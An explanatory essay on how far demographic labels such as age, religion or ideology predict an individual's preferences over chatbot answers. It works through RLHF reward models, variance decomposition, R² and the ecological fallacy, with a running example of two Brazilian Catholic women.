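# How well demographic attributes predict an individual's preferences over AI model outputs

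## The question: what a group label tells you about one person's preferences

Companies that build AI chatbots tune them on people's judgments of which answers they prefer or consider harmful. People often disagree about the same answers, and researchers have looked for the sources of the disagreement in age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion and politics. They do so partly to find out whom a chatbot serves badly, and partly because a developer who knew what a group prefers could tailor answers to its members. Whether this tailoring works depends on how well a group label predicts one member's preferences, which is a narrower question than whether groups differ.

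*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." One affirms the user's religion ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while the other is secular and reminds her that healing takes time. The paper's example involves two hypothetical user bases with different values. Suppose instead that the difference is between two women, Ana and Beatriz, who are both 34, Brazilian and Catholic. Ana wants the religious reply. Beatriz, who goes to church at Christmas, finds it presumptuous coming from a machine and picks the secular one. The developer knows their age, gender, country and religion, and must decide which reply to give each woman.

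Ana's and Beatriz's entries are identical, so any rule that uses only those four facts gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. If 60% of women with this profile prefer the religious reply, the best possible rule is right about 60% of them, and the developer can't tell from the file who the other 40% are. More attributes might separate Ana from Beatriz, but each split leaves fewer people per category to learn from, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. The case is invented but plausible. Zhang and colleagues put such choices to 15,000 people in five countries, including Brazil, and found wide differences within every country.

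### How judgments become training

A rater (many papers say "annotator") is a person who scores a text or chooses between model answers. An item is what the rater judges: a text, a model answer, or a pair of answers to one prompt. Judgments come in several forms, and the form limits what anyone can learn about the rater.

A score is the simplest way to record a preference. The rater marks an answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or moves a slider. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to chatbots about subjects of their own choosing and placed each of up to four opening answers on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each placement as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from the rater, so that one score would not anchor the next. Scores show how strongly someone feels,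 and a researcher can derive a ranking from them but can't recover scores from a ranking. However, some people consistently score higher than others, so one rater's 70 may mean the same as another's 90, and a researcher can mistake this habit for a difference in taste.

Developers mostly train on pairwise preferences, in which the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual scales, which are a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better" and an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be bad, since both answers may be wrong.

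A choice between two answers also can't reveal a preference that neither answer meets. Zhang and colleagues compare it to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If Ana and Beatriz had seen two secular replies, they might well have chosen the same one, and the dataset would not show how their preferences differ. A finding that two groups prefer the same answers is therefore weaker evidence of shared preferences when the answers offered were less varied.

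Safety labels, unlike preference ratings, record whether a rater judges an answer safe or unsafe, offensive or not. Written guidelines pull raters toward one standard and so hide part of their personal disagreement. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave their raters no guidelines. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters, told to follow a set of preferences, apply the instructions or their own values.

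Whatever form the judgments take, they cover only the answers people have read. To extend them to new answers, developers train a reward model, which predicts from human judgments which answer people will prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described what became the standard method. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. AI models now supply many of the judgments, though according to Lambert the leading companies still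 value human comparisons highly.

The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a single number, r, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two replies have equal numbers, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies about loss, and 70 choose the secular one. The best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 0.70, which is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85 in favour of the secular reply. The formula has no term for the rater, so it treats Ana's and Beatriz's choices as two noisy readings of one quantity, and the 30 dissenting choices only make the gap somewhat smaller.

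Even that trace mostly disappears in the last step. The secular reply always earns the higher reward, so training pushes the language model toward it for all users, limited only by a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. When a prompt has two candidate answers, the result is close to a majority vote. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that RLHF as developers now practise it aims at average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences among individuals and groups. The preferences also come from few people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to a broader notion of human values.

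### One default, one version per group, one version per person

A developer who wants to account for the disagreement can give the reward model another input, so that it computes r(prompt, answer, group) or r(prompt, answer, person) instead of r(prompt, answer). An easier option is to leave the reward model alone and describe the group or person in the chatbot's instructions.

Giving everyone the same default is the simplest approach, and it suits matters on which nearly all users agree, such as getting facts right. Where users disagree, the default still reflects somebody's preferences, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the likely result a "Silicon Valley default". In the running example, the default is the secular reply, which suits Beatriz and 40% of the women who share her profile.

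A separate version for each person could suit both women, but it requires a record of what each person has liked before, and most users haven't left enough of one. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this lack of data as the reason for grouping users with similar preferences, as designers of recommendation systems did earlier. New users are the hardest case because they have no history. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

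A version for each group or culture is an option between the two. The developer learns from many people at once and can apply the result to a newcomer who has filled in a sign-up form. Brazilian Catholic women of 34 now get the religious reply, and the share who get what they want rises from 40% to 60%, a group that now includes Ana but no longer includes Beatriz. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, proposes combining the approaches, with the default for new users, a group version for occasional users, and an individual version once there is enough data.

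All of this assumes that membership of a group predicts what an individual prefers. The same survey builds this assumption into its mathematics by defining a group, or "persona", as a set of users who each share every preference of the persona. This is true by definition when the developer assembles the group by preference, such as everyone who wants explanations a schoolchild could follow. When the group is assembled by age or nationality, it is an empirical claim, and Ana and Beatriz are a counterexample. The two kinds of group are easy to confuse because they share a name.

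A label that predicts preferences is useful to a developer only if it also changes what the developer would do. If 80% of one group and 60% of another prefer the secular reply, the groups differ by 20 points, but the secular reply is still the best version for both. Separate versions help only where the groups' majorities prefer different replies.

### Which facts about a person count as demographic

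Some of the predictors used in studies are closer in kind to the judgment being studied than others. Birthplace, age and, for most people, ethnicity and gender are either fixed or change for reasons unrelated to opinion. Religion is the main example of an affiliation, which a person may inherit but can also join or leave. Education and occupation are also acquired, though people seldom think of them as allegiances. Attitudes are what a person believes or values, and they include political ideology because studies can measure it only by asking people what they think or where they place themselves.

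Researchers differ on which attributes they count as demographic. Kirk and colleagues counted religion among their basic demographics, along with age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment, marital status, command of English, and countries of birth and residence, but not ideology. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which compares chatbots by group of user, treats political affiliation as one of three "demographic axes", alongside age and ethnicity. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) lists age range, race, political affiliation and the importance of religion in the rater's life among its demographic attributes. The importance of religion is an attitude even where religious affiliation is not. Ana and Beatriz are both Catholic, but they would answer that question differently.

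The choice changes the answer to whether demographics predict preferences. Imagine a set of ratings in which age, gender, ethnicity and birthplace together account for 3% of the variation, and ideology for another 7%. A paper that files ideology under demographics reports 10%. A paper that does not reports 3%, from the same ratings. (The measure behind such percentages is explained variance, or R², which runs from 0 to 1.)

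The larger figure is also partly circular. Someone who calls herself a conservative has already disclosed much of what she thinks about abortion, so using her ideology to predict her rating of a chatbot's answer about abortion partly predicts an opinion from itself. The advantage shrinks on subjects further from politics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) estimates that political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% in confidence in banks.

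Ideology can still be a good predictor, but users have to report it themselves, whereas a developer can often get their country and age from their account. Asking users about their politics is already close to asking them about their preferences. A strong result for ideology is therefore better evidence for adapting to what people say about themselves than for adapting to census categories.

### Averages, predictions and service

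The claim that preferences "vary by demographics" may mean that group averages differ, that a group label predicts an individual's preferences, or that an existing system serves some groups badly. Writers regularly treat evidence for one of these as proof of the others.

A group effect is the difference between groups' average ratings over all items, and with enough raters even a small difference can be established with near certainty. If 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A, with 10,000 raters in each, the gap is about 14 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Yet a developer who uses the group label to predict one person's choice will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A paper that reports only the gap will therefore make group-specific versions of a model look far more promising than the prediction accuracy warrants.

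The ecological fallacy is reading a group's average as a fact about each member. A similar problem arises in evaluating AI models. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that a model can closely match the averages of demographic groups while getting every individual prediction wrong, because it predicts the centre of the group each time. If half of a group rates an answer 1 and the other half rates it 5, predicting 3 for everyone matches the group's average exactly but misses each person's rating by two points.

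Poor service is a separate matter because it depends on the system as well as the people. A chatbot that writes clumsy Hindi serves Hindi speakers badly even if they want just what English speakers want. A model can also be right about the population's average preference but wrong about each group's. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. They present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. Who supplies the feedback also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that when members of only one group chose the chatbot, people outside that group tended to be less satisfied with it.

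A demographic label can be nearly useless for predicting one person's preferences and still be the right tool for finding defaults that serve a group poorly. If a default suits 55% of one group and 45% of another, the label is little help in predicting what any one member prefers, but the gap may affect millions of people. Wu and Bodhwani defend using demographic attributes to define and audit a population, but reject using them to assume that a group has one viewpoint. A developer who finds such a gap can recruit more raters from the poorly served group, or widen the range of answers that raters compare, without knowing what any particular member wants.

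## How the variation in ratings divides among items, groups, persons and chance

Suppose Beatriz reads the religious reply and gives it 38 on a slider that runs from 1 to 100. Part of that score comes from the reply itself, part from tendencies she shares with other Catholics, part from Beatriz alone, and part from the moment at which she happened to let go of the slider. Researchers who want to know how much a group label can predict write every rating as a sum of such parts:

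rating = overall mean + item + group effect + group-by-item interaction + person effect + person-by-item interaction + chance

The sum might come out like this for Beatriz, with invented numbers and with Catholics as her group.

| Term | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | Average of all raters' scores for all answers | 60 |
| Item | How much lower raters in general score this reply | −5 |
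| Group effect | How much higher Catholics score answers in general | +2 |
| Group-by-item interaction | Catholics' extra liking for this reply in particular | +8 |
| Person effect | How much lower Beatriz scores answers in general than other Catholics do | −6 |
| Person-by-item interaction | Beatriz's own lasting reaction to this reply | −25 |
| Chance | What would change if she scored it again another day | +4 |
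| Her rating | | 38 |

Each term measures what the terms above it leave unexplained. The first three add up to 57, so Catholics would average 57 on this reply if they reacted to it as other raters do. They actually average 65, and the extra 8 points are the group-by-item interaction. Ana's and Beatriz's scores both start from 65 and differ only because of the last three terms.

For a developer choosing which answer to show, the interaction between group and answer matters more than the group effect. If Catholics score every answer 2 points higher than other people do, both groups still have the same favourite. A developer has reason to show Catholics a different answer only if the gap between the groups varies from one answer to another.

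Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use other names for these parts in *Noise* (2021), a book about professionals, such as judges and insurance underwriters, who ought to reach the same verdict on the same case. They call differences in overall severity "level noise" and differences in how each professional responds to particular cases "pattern noise", which includes a passing component, "occasion noise". Beatriz's −6 would be level noise, and her −25 and +4 would be pattern noise. The word "noise" suits prison sentences, on which judges should agree, better than it suits replies about grief, because Beatriz's lasting dislike of the religious reply is just what a developer would want to know about her.

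### Shares of the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance. If the terms are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so each term accounts for a share of it.

Suppose ratings on a 100-point slider have a standard deviation of 20 points, and therefore a variance of 400. Items account for 40% of this variance, the group effect for 1%, the group-by-item interaction for 2%, person effects for 12%, and the person-by-item interaction and chance together for 45%. The group effect's variance is then 4, so if there are two groups of equal size, each group's average lies 2 points from the overall mean and the two averages differ by 4 points. Person effects have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so two members of the same group will usually differ in leniency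 by more than the two group averages do.

Studies of ratings often report both marginal R², the share of variance explained by the rater's attributes alone, and conditional R², the share explained by the attributes and the item together. In this dataset, predictions by a developer who knew exactly how each group scores each answer would have a marginal R² of 3% and a conditional R² of 43%. Most of the 43% comes from differences among the answers.

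Many regressions would find less than 3%, because they leave the interaction out. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) fitted one equation to each of ten datasets of text ratings. The equation has a term for each rater attribute and a separate starting level for each text, but no term that lets a group respond differently to different texts. Applied to the invented dataset, it would give a marginal R² of 1% and a conditional R² of 41%, and the interaction's 2% would be left in the unexplained remainder. In the ten real datasets, that remainder ranged from 25% to 70% of the variance. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it also ignores combinations of attributes. Its marginal R² therefore underestimates how much group labels could predict, though a small value is still a reason to expect little from them.

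The intraclass correlation measures agreement between raters. It is usually the item's share of the variance, which equals the correlation between two randomly chosen people's scores for the same items. In the invented dataset it is 0.40. The correlation rises to 0.43 if both people come from the same group, because they also share the group effect and the interaction. Assuming two groups of equal size, it is 0.37 for people from different groups, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.43 reflects all the demographic information in the dataset.

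The intraclass correlation for ratings of chatbot answers can be lower than 0.40. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, each with two answers, and had Americans score the answers on a 1–100 slider. For people who read the answers as text, the intraclass correlation was 0.24, so about three quarters of the variation in single scores came from something other than the answer. This was even though the researchers had removed offensive and distressing material, on which people might disagree more.

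Averaging makes the picture look very different. If one rater's intraclass correlation is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine or so people who scored each text answer, this gives 0.74, which the researchers describe as near good. Educational testers built a method called generalizability theory on the distinction between one score and an average. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method in two stages. It first estimates how much single scores vary because of students, tasks and raters (a "G study"), then calculates how reliable averages over several tasks and raters would be (a "D study"). Two human raters marking two writing tasks reached a coefficient of 0.81, where 1 is perfect reliability, and two AI raters reached 0.71. But the average of nine people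 measures how good an answer is to people in general, so it does not make an individual such as Beatriz any easier to predict.

Researchers also use "intraclass correlation" for the rater's share of the variance, so readers have to check which variance is in the numerator. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models in language teaching, attributes 27–33% of the variance in practitioners' scores to rater severity. It takes the other 67–73% as evidence that the practitioners recognise the same underlying quality. That does not follow, because its equation has a term only for the rater, so the remainder mixes item quality, personal taste and chance.

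### What the percentage is a percentage of

Group labels explain 3% of the total variance in the invented dataset. But 40% of the variance comes from differences between items, which no fact about a rater could explain. Raters differ from one another only in the other 60%, and the labels explain 5% of that (3/60). Both figures are correct, but if a paper reports one without its denominator, readers may compare it with a figure from another paper that uses the other denominator.

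The 3% also depends on which answers the researchers happened to include. Suppose they add some gibberish that everyone scores near zero. The item variance rises, say from 40 units to 100, while the raters differ from one another as much as before. The labels now explain 3 units out of 160, a little under 2%, though nothing about the people or their groups has changed. The 5% stays where it was. Broukhim and colleagues' data show how much the choice of items can matter. They recalculated the intraclass correlation for text raters on two subsets of 30 prompts and got 0.15 and 0.09, compared with 0.24 on all 100. (Smaller samples also make the estimate less stable.)

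Knowing a rater's group improves the prediction only slightly. Someone who knows only an answer's average score will typically be off by about 15.5 points, the square root of 60% of the total variance of 400. Someone who also knows the rater's group, and how that group scores this answer, will typically be off by 15.1.

### From a gap between averages to explained variance

Papers often report the gap between two groups and not an R². One can be turned into the other if the gap is in units of the standard deviation within each group, a measure called d. Suppose two groups are equal in size, the standard deviation within each is s, and their averages differ by d × s. Each group's average lies ds/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is (ds/2)², or d²s²/4. The variance within groups is s². The label's share is the first divided by the sum of the two:

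R² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4)

A gap of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) between the average scores of two equal-sized groups accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores, and a gap of 0.2 accounts for about 1%. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other 64% of the time at d = 0.5 and 56% of the time at d = 0.2.

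Gaps of this size are normal for human groups. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026), which tests how well language models imitate varied populations, cites typical differences between groups of real people of d = 0.1 to 0.5 in the Big Five personality traits, and notes that statisticians call 1.2 "very large". By the formula, a typical personality gap explains between 0.25% and 6% of the variance, and a "very large" one explains 26%. If tastes in chatbot answers vary between groups about as much as personality does, a label that splits people in two will explain at most a few percent of the variance in those tastes.

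The formula changes when one group is small. If the group makes up a share p of the raters, R² becomes p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²). A group that makes up 5% of raters and differs from the rest by a full standard deviation explains only about 4.5% of the variance, compared with 20% for two equal halves that differ by the same amount. R² can therefore be low even when the members of a minority differ greatly from everyone else.

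A large enough sample makes even a tiny gap statistically significant. With n raters in each group, the gap divided by its standard error is about d × √(n/2). This ratio grows with n, but R² does not. At d = 0.02, the demographic label explains one ten-thousandth of the variance, yet with 20,000 people in each group the gap is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for significance.

Researchers can reach such numbers by accident if they count ratings instead of raters. Suppose 500 people rate 100 answers each, with the shares of variance used above. A test that treats these as 50,000 independent ratings understates the standard error by a factor of nearly five, because all 100 ratings from a lenient person reflect that leniency, and averaging them does not remove it. A gap that looks like four or five standard errors may therefore be only one.

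### Choices instead of scores

The same arithmetic works for a choice between two answers if 1 stands for choosing X and 0 for choosing the other. If 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer X, the overall share is 50% and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group lies 0.1 from the overall share, so the variance between groups is 0.01. The label explains 4%. For two equal groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and an average share p,

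R² = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4p(1 − p))

Although R² is only 4% in this example, using the group label raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 60%, which a developer might find useful. If 65% of one group and 55% of the other prefer X, R² falls to about 1% and the label never changes the predicted choice, because X is the best guess for both groups.

In a survey of 5,119 people, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 27% of American men and 20% of American women use chatbots daily. The difference is almost certainly real, since a 7-point gap would be nearly six standard errors in a simple random sample of that size split evenly by gender. But it is almost useless for guessing whether one person uses a chatbot daily. If men and women are treated as equal halves, gender explains about 0.7% of the variance in daily use, and the best guess for anyone of either gender is that they do not use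 one daily.

Age is a much better predictor. According to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 ever use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30–49, 42% of those aged 50–64 and 23% of those 65 and over. In a population split equally between the youngest and oldest groups, age explains about 19% of the variance, and the best guess is that a younger person uses chatbots and an older person does not. Comparing only the extremes makes age look more predictive, however. The figure falls to about 12% if all four age groups are included and treated as equal in size, which is only roughly true, and to 0.3% if only the two youngest groups are compared.

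Pew's figures measure who uses chatbots, not which answers people like. A 25-year-old user may want the same answers as a 70-year-old and different ones from another 25-year-old. Pew's figures do show that the formula has no built-in tendency to return small numbers, since R² is large where a demographic attribute strongly predicts a behaviour.

Choices between answers also differ from scores because a rater's leniency cancels out. Suppose Beatriz gives the secular reply 66 and the religious reply 38. Her 66 is the overall mean of 60, plus 4 for the reply, 2 for her group, −3 for Catholics' reaction to this reply, −6 for her severity, 10 for her own liking and −1 for chance. The 60, the 2 and the −6 are also part of her 38, so they don't affect the 28-point difference. A rater who scored everything 20 points lower would still choose the secular reply.

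The Bradley–Terry formula works the same way, since it uses only the difference between two rewards. So groups can differ in their pairwise preferences only through the group-by-item interaction, and persons only through the person-by-item interaction. In the invented dataset, the variance of the difference between two scores consists of 80 units from the items, 4 from the group-by-item interaction, and 90 from the person-by-item interaction and chance. Group labels explain 4/174, or 2.3%, of this variance, compared with 3% of the variance in scores. Person effects, which accounted for 12% of the variance in scores, contribute nothing to the difference.

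Leniency does not cancel perfectly when one person's scores for two answers are compared, because someone who gives 100 to every decent answer will report a tie where a stricter rater would show a preference. Still, the cancellation is a reason to be careful with good results on predicting scores. A model that learns only which raters are lenient can reach a good R² on data like L2-Bench's, where severity accounts for about 30% of the variance, without being able to predict which of two answers a person would choose.

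### Telling taste from chance

The last two terms of the sum are the hardest to separate. The first five predict a score of 59 for Beatriz on the religious reply, and she gave 38. The 21-point gap could be a dislike of 25 points offset by a slip of 4, or a dislike of 5 points plus a bad mood that lowered her score by another 16. If she rates the reply only once, we can't tell which from the data. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which uses a method from generalizability theory to study disagreement among seven language models scoring the same texts, notes that its own remainder also mixes random noise with systematic differences in how particular models read particular texts.

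Researchers can separate taste from chance by asking people to rate the same things twice. They count whatever repeats across sessions as taste and the rest as chance. If Beatriz scores the reply 34 a week later and 36 the week after that, her dislike is real. Psychologists who study taste do this routinely. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people judged artworks and faces in two sessions, and the researchers estimated separate variances for the judge, the picture, the session and each pairing of the three.

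Taste divides into a shared part and a private part. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated faces for dominance twice. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62, while the ratings of two different people correlated at only 0.37, so about 60% of the stable variation was shared and 40% was private. For judgements of how masculine or feminine a face looked, the same two correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so little of the stable variation was private. For voices, by contrast, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes 59% to 75% of the stable variation to private taste, depending on the kind of singing or speech.

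These studies disagree about whether leniency counts as taste. Including it raises the private share for voices to between 80% and 90%. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of artworks, explains that a person's generally high scores may reflect a real enthusiasm for art or just a habit of using the top of the scale, and takes no strong view on which. For a developer who wants to know which answer to show, the measure that excludes leniency is the relevant one, because leniency cannot change a choice between two answers.

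Chance limits how accurate any predictor can be, including one that uses a person's own past ratings. Suppose the 45% in the invented dataset consists of 20 points of lasting taste and 25 points of chance. Even a perfect model of every rater could not have an R² above 75%. The predictable variance that distinguishes raters from one another is 1 + 2 + 12 + 20, or 35 points. Group labels account for 3 of those points, or nearly 9%. So the same labels explain 3% of the total variance, 5% if the denominator leaves out the items, and 9% if it also leaves out chance.

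The correlation between a person's first and second ratings is the largest share of the variance in one set of ratings that any predictor could explain. In the voice study it averaged 0.49, so the limit for a typical participant was about 49%. The limit is the correlation itself, not its square, because both sets of ratings contain chance variation and a perfect prediction would contain none.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurately their choices between chatbot answers can be predicted, and that limit may be low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally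 called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only ten participants, these percentages are rough estimates.

If people repeat 68% of their choices, the best possible predictor would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, provided that their leanings did not change over the three days and that they were not simply remembering their earlier choices. Suppose each person leans toward one answer in each pair and chooses it with probability q on any given day. The chance of choosing the same answer twice is then q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every pair, 68% repetition means q = 0.8, and a predictor that always knew which way the person leaned would be right 80% of the time. If people are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices, but the best predictor would be right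 only 68% of the time.

The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs that people had judged clearly different, and it predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training 72.8% of the time. The same reasoning puts the ceiling for those pairs between 74% and 85%, so an accuracy that looks mediocre against 100% may be close to the best possible.

Chance may also account for some of the variance that demographics don't explain. Hu and Collier suggest that their unexplained variance might come from personality, moral and political beliefs, or lived experience that the datasets do not record, and some of it probably does. But with a single rating per person and text, their regression cannot separate the effects of unrecorded beliefs from random errors such as careless clicks, and asking raters more questions would not explain those errors.

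### Why group averages correlate so strongly

Averages hide both private taste and chance, so relationships between groups can look much stronger than relationships between people. The classic demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. At the time, researchers who lacked data on individuals often correlated percentages for areas instead. For example, they might compare districts' immigrant shares with their crime rates and draw conclusions about immigrants. Robinson tested this practice with data from the 1930 United States census, which recorded whether people aged ten and over could read and write.

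He calculated each correlation separately across persons, the 48 states, and the Census Bureau's nine groups of states.

| Relationship | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Squaring the correlations in the first row gives R². The percentage of Black residents explains about 89% of the variation in illiteracy among the nine divisions, but race explains only about 4% of the variation among individuals. The divisional figure therefore greatly overstates how well race predicts whether a person could read. About 16% of Black Americans and 3% of white Americans were illiterate, so guessing that a Black American was illiterate would have been wrong about five times in six.

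In the second row, even the sign changes. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States. Yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where the other residents were well educated. A researcher with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

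Robinson explained how this can happen with a table for each area. New England had 6.7 million people over the age of nine, of whom 76,000 were Black, 244,000 were illiterate, and 4,000 were both. The area correlation uses only the percentages who were Black (1.1%) and illiterate (3.6%), while the individual correlation also depends on how many people were both. The percentages would be the same whether all 76,000 Black residents were illiterate or none were, so they put almost no limit on the relationship between race and literacy within the area.

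His general formula connects the two kinds of correlation. Let r be the correlation across persons, r_e the correlation across areas, and r_w the average correlation among persons within areas. Let a and b be the shares of the variance in the two characteristics that lie between areas. Rearranged, Robinson's formula is

r = √(ab) × r_e + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × r_w

The shares a and b are what the rest of this analysis calls R², the share of variance explained by knowing only which area a person lives in. When they are small, even a very strong correlation between areas adds little to the correlation between persons. Robinson also noted that merging small areas into larger ones tends to raise the area correlation, as merging states into divisions did here. He concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones.

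The sociologist Hanan Selvin later named the ecological fallacy. According to an article from Harvard Medical School, researchers at Harvard's school of public health did a reanalysis and accepted Robinson's calculations, but thought that others had read too much into them. Area figures are poor evidence about individuals but can be good evidence about areas, such as what kind of schooling a state gave its residents.

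The same formula applies when researchers compare countries' tastes in chatbot answers. Suppose that country accounts for 25% of the variance in how religious people are and 4% of the variance in how much they like the religious reply about loss, and that the national averages of the two correlate at 0.9. The first part of the formula is then √(0.25 × 0.04) × 0.9, or 0.09. If religious and secular people within each country liked the reply equally well, the correlation across persons would be 0.09, and religiosity would explain 81% of the differences between countries but less than 1% of the differences between people. If the correlation within countries were strong instead, religiosity would be a good predictor for individuals. A chart of national averages would look the same in both cases.

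## How much rater attributes explain when people judge texts

Hu and Collier fitted their regression to ten real datasets and found that the raters' recorded attributes explain between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The invented figure of 3% used above is therefore realistic.

The raters in these datasets judged how toxic or offensive a post was, how polite an email was, how positive a tweet sounded, whether a reply was ironic, whether a post expressed social bias, and whether someone's behaviour in a story was acceptable. Most of the texts come from Twitter and Reddit, and none comes from a chatbot. Hu and Collier do not say when the raters did this work, but the papers introducing the datasets appeared between 2018 and 2023, so the ratings are at least three years old. At least half of the datasets are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Most of the raters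 were Americans who were paid for the work.

### The regression and its results

The regression estimates an effect for each rater attribute and a baseline for each text. Marginal R² is the share of variance explained by the attributes alone, and conditional R² is the share explained by the attributes and texts together. Hu and Collier also tried adding a term for each rater, but left it out because it barely changed the estimated effects of the attributes. Each rater's own severity is therefore part of the unexplained variance.

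The last column of the table is new and gives the attributes' share of the variance that does not come from the texts. Two of the datasets are from POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's (2023) collection of ratings. Two toxicity datasets come from Kumar and colleagues (2021) and from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021).

| What raters judged | Attributes available | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | Share of non-text variance |
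|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of behaviour (volunteers, 87 countries) | Basic | 0.005 | 0.513 | 1.0% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Basic | 0.014 | 0.454 | 2.5% |
| Toxicity of tweets (volunteers, 87 countries) | Basic | 0.017 | 0.432 | 2.9% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | Basic | 0.029 | 0.319 | 4.1% |
| Social bias in posts | Basic | 0.031 | 0.758 | 11.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Basic, attitudes | 0.036 | 0.329 | 5.1% |
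| Toxicity of tweets (Sap and colleagues) | Basic, attitudes | 0.045 | 0.611 | 10.4% |
| Irony of replies | Basic | 0.091 | 0.289 | 11.3% |
| Acceptability of behaviour (paid raters) | Basic | 0.097 | 0.432 | 14.6% |
| Toxicity of posts (Kumar and colleagues) | Basic, attitudes, behaviour | 0.106 | 0.349 | 14.0% |

Hu and Collier give the range of marginal R² as 1.4% to 10.6%, but their table also includes a value of 0.5%, for volunteers who judged behaviour. In their abstract, they say marginal R² is below 10% for every dataset, but the largest value is 10.6%.

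The last column gives the attributes' share of the variance that the texts don't account for. For politeness, the emails account for 0.454 − 0.014 = 0.440 of the variance, which leaves 0.560 for differences between raters and for chance. The attributes' 0.014 is 2.5% of that. For offensiveness, the comments account for 0.290, so the attributes' share is 0.029 / 0.710, or about 4%. For the Kumar dataset, the posts account for 0.243, so the share is 0.106 / 0.757, or 14%.

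This changes the order of the datasets. The attributes explain only 3% of all the variance in judgments of social bias, fifth from the bottom, but 11% of the non-text variance. Raters largely agreed on which posts were biased, so there was little disagreement for any attribute to explain. Even in the best case in the last column, where attributes explain 14.6% of the non-text variance, they reduce the typical error of a prediction by less than 8%, because 1 − √(1 − 0.146) is 0.076. For politeness the reduction is a little over 1%.

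### Do attitudes add anything?

Three of the ten datasets recorded raters' attitudes in addition to facts such as age and gender, and their average marginal R² is 6.2%, compared with 4.1% for the other seven. This is weak evidence that attitudes explain more of the variation in ratings than basic demographics alone, because the irony ratings and one set of behaviour ratings reach 9% to 10% with only basic demographics, well above two of the three datasets that recorded attitudes. The datasets also differ in task, rating scale, and raters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the attributes recorded.

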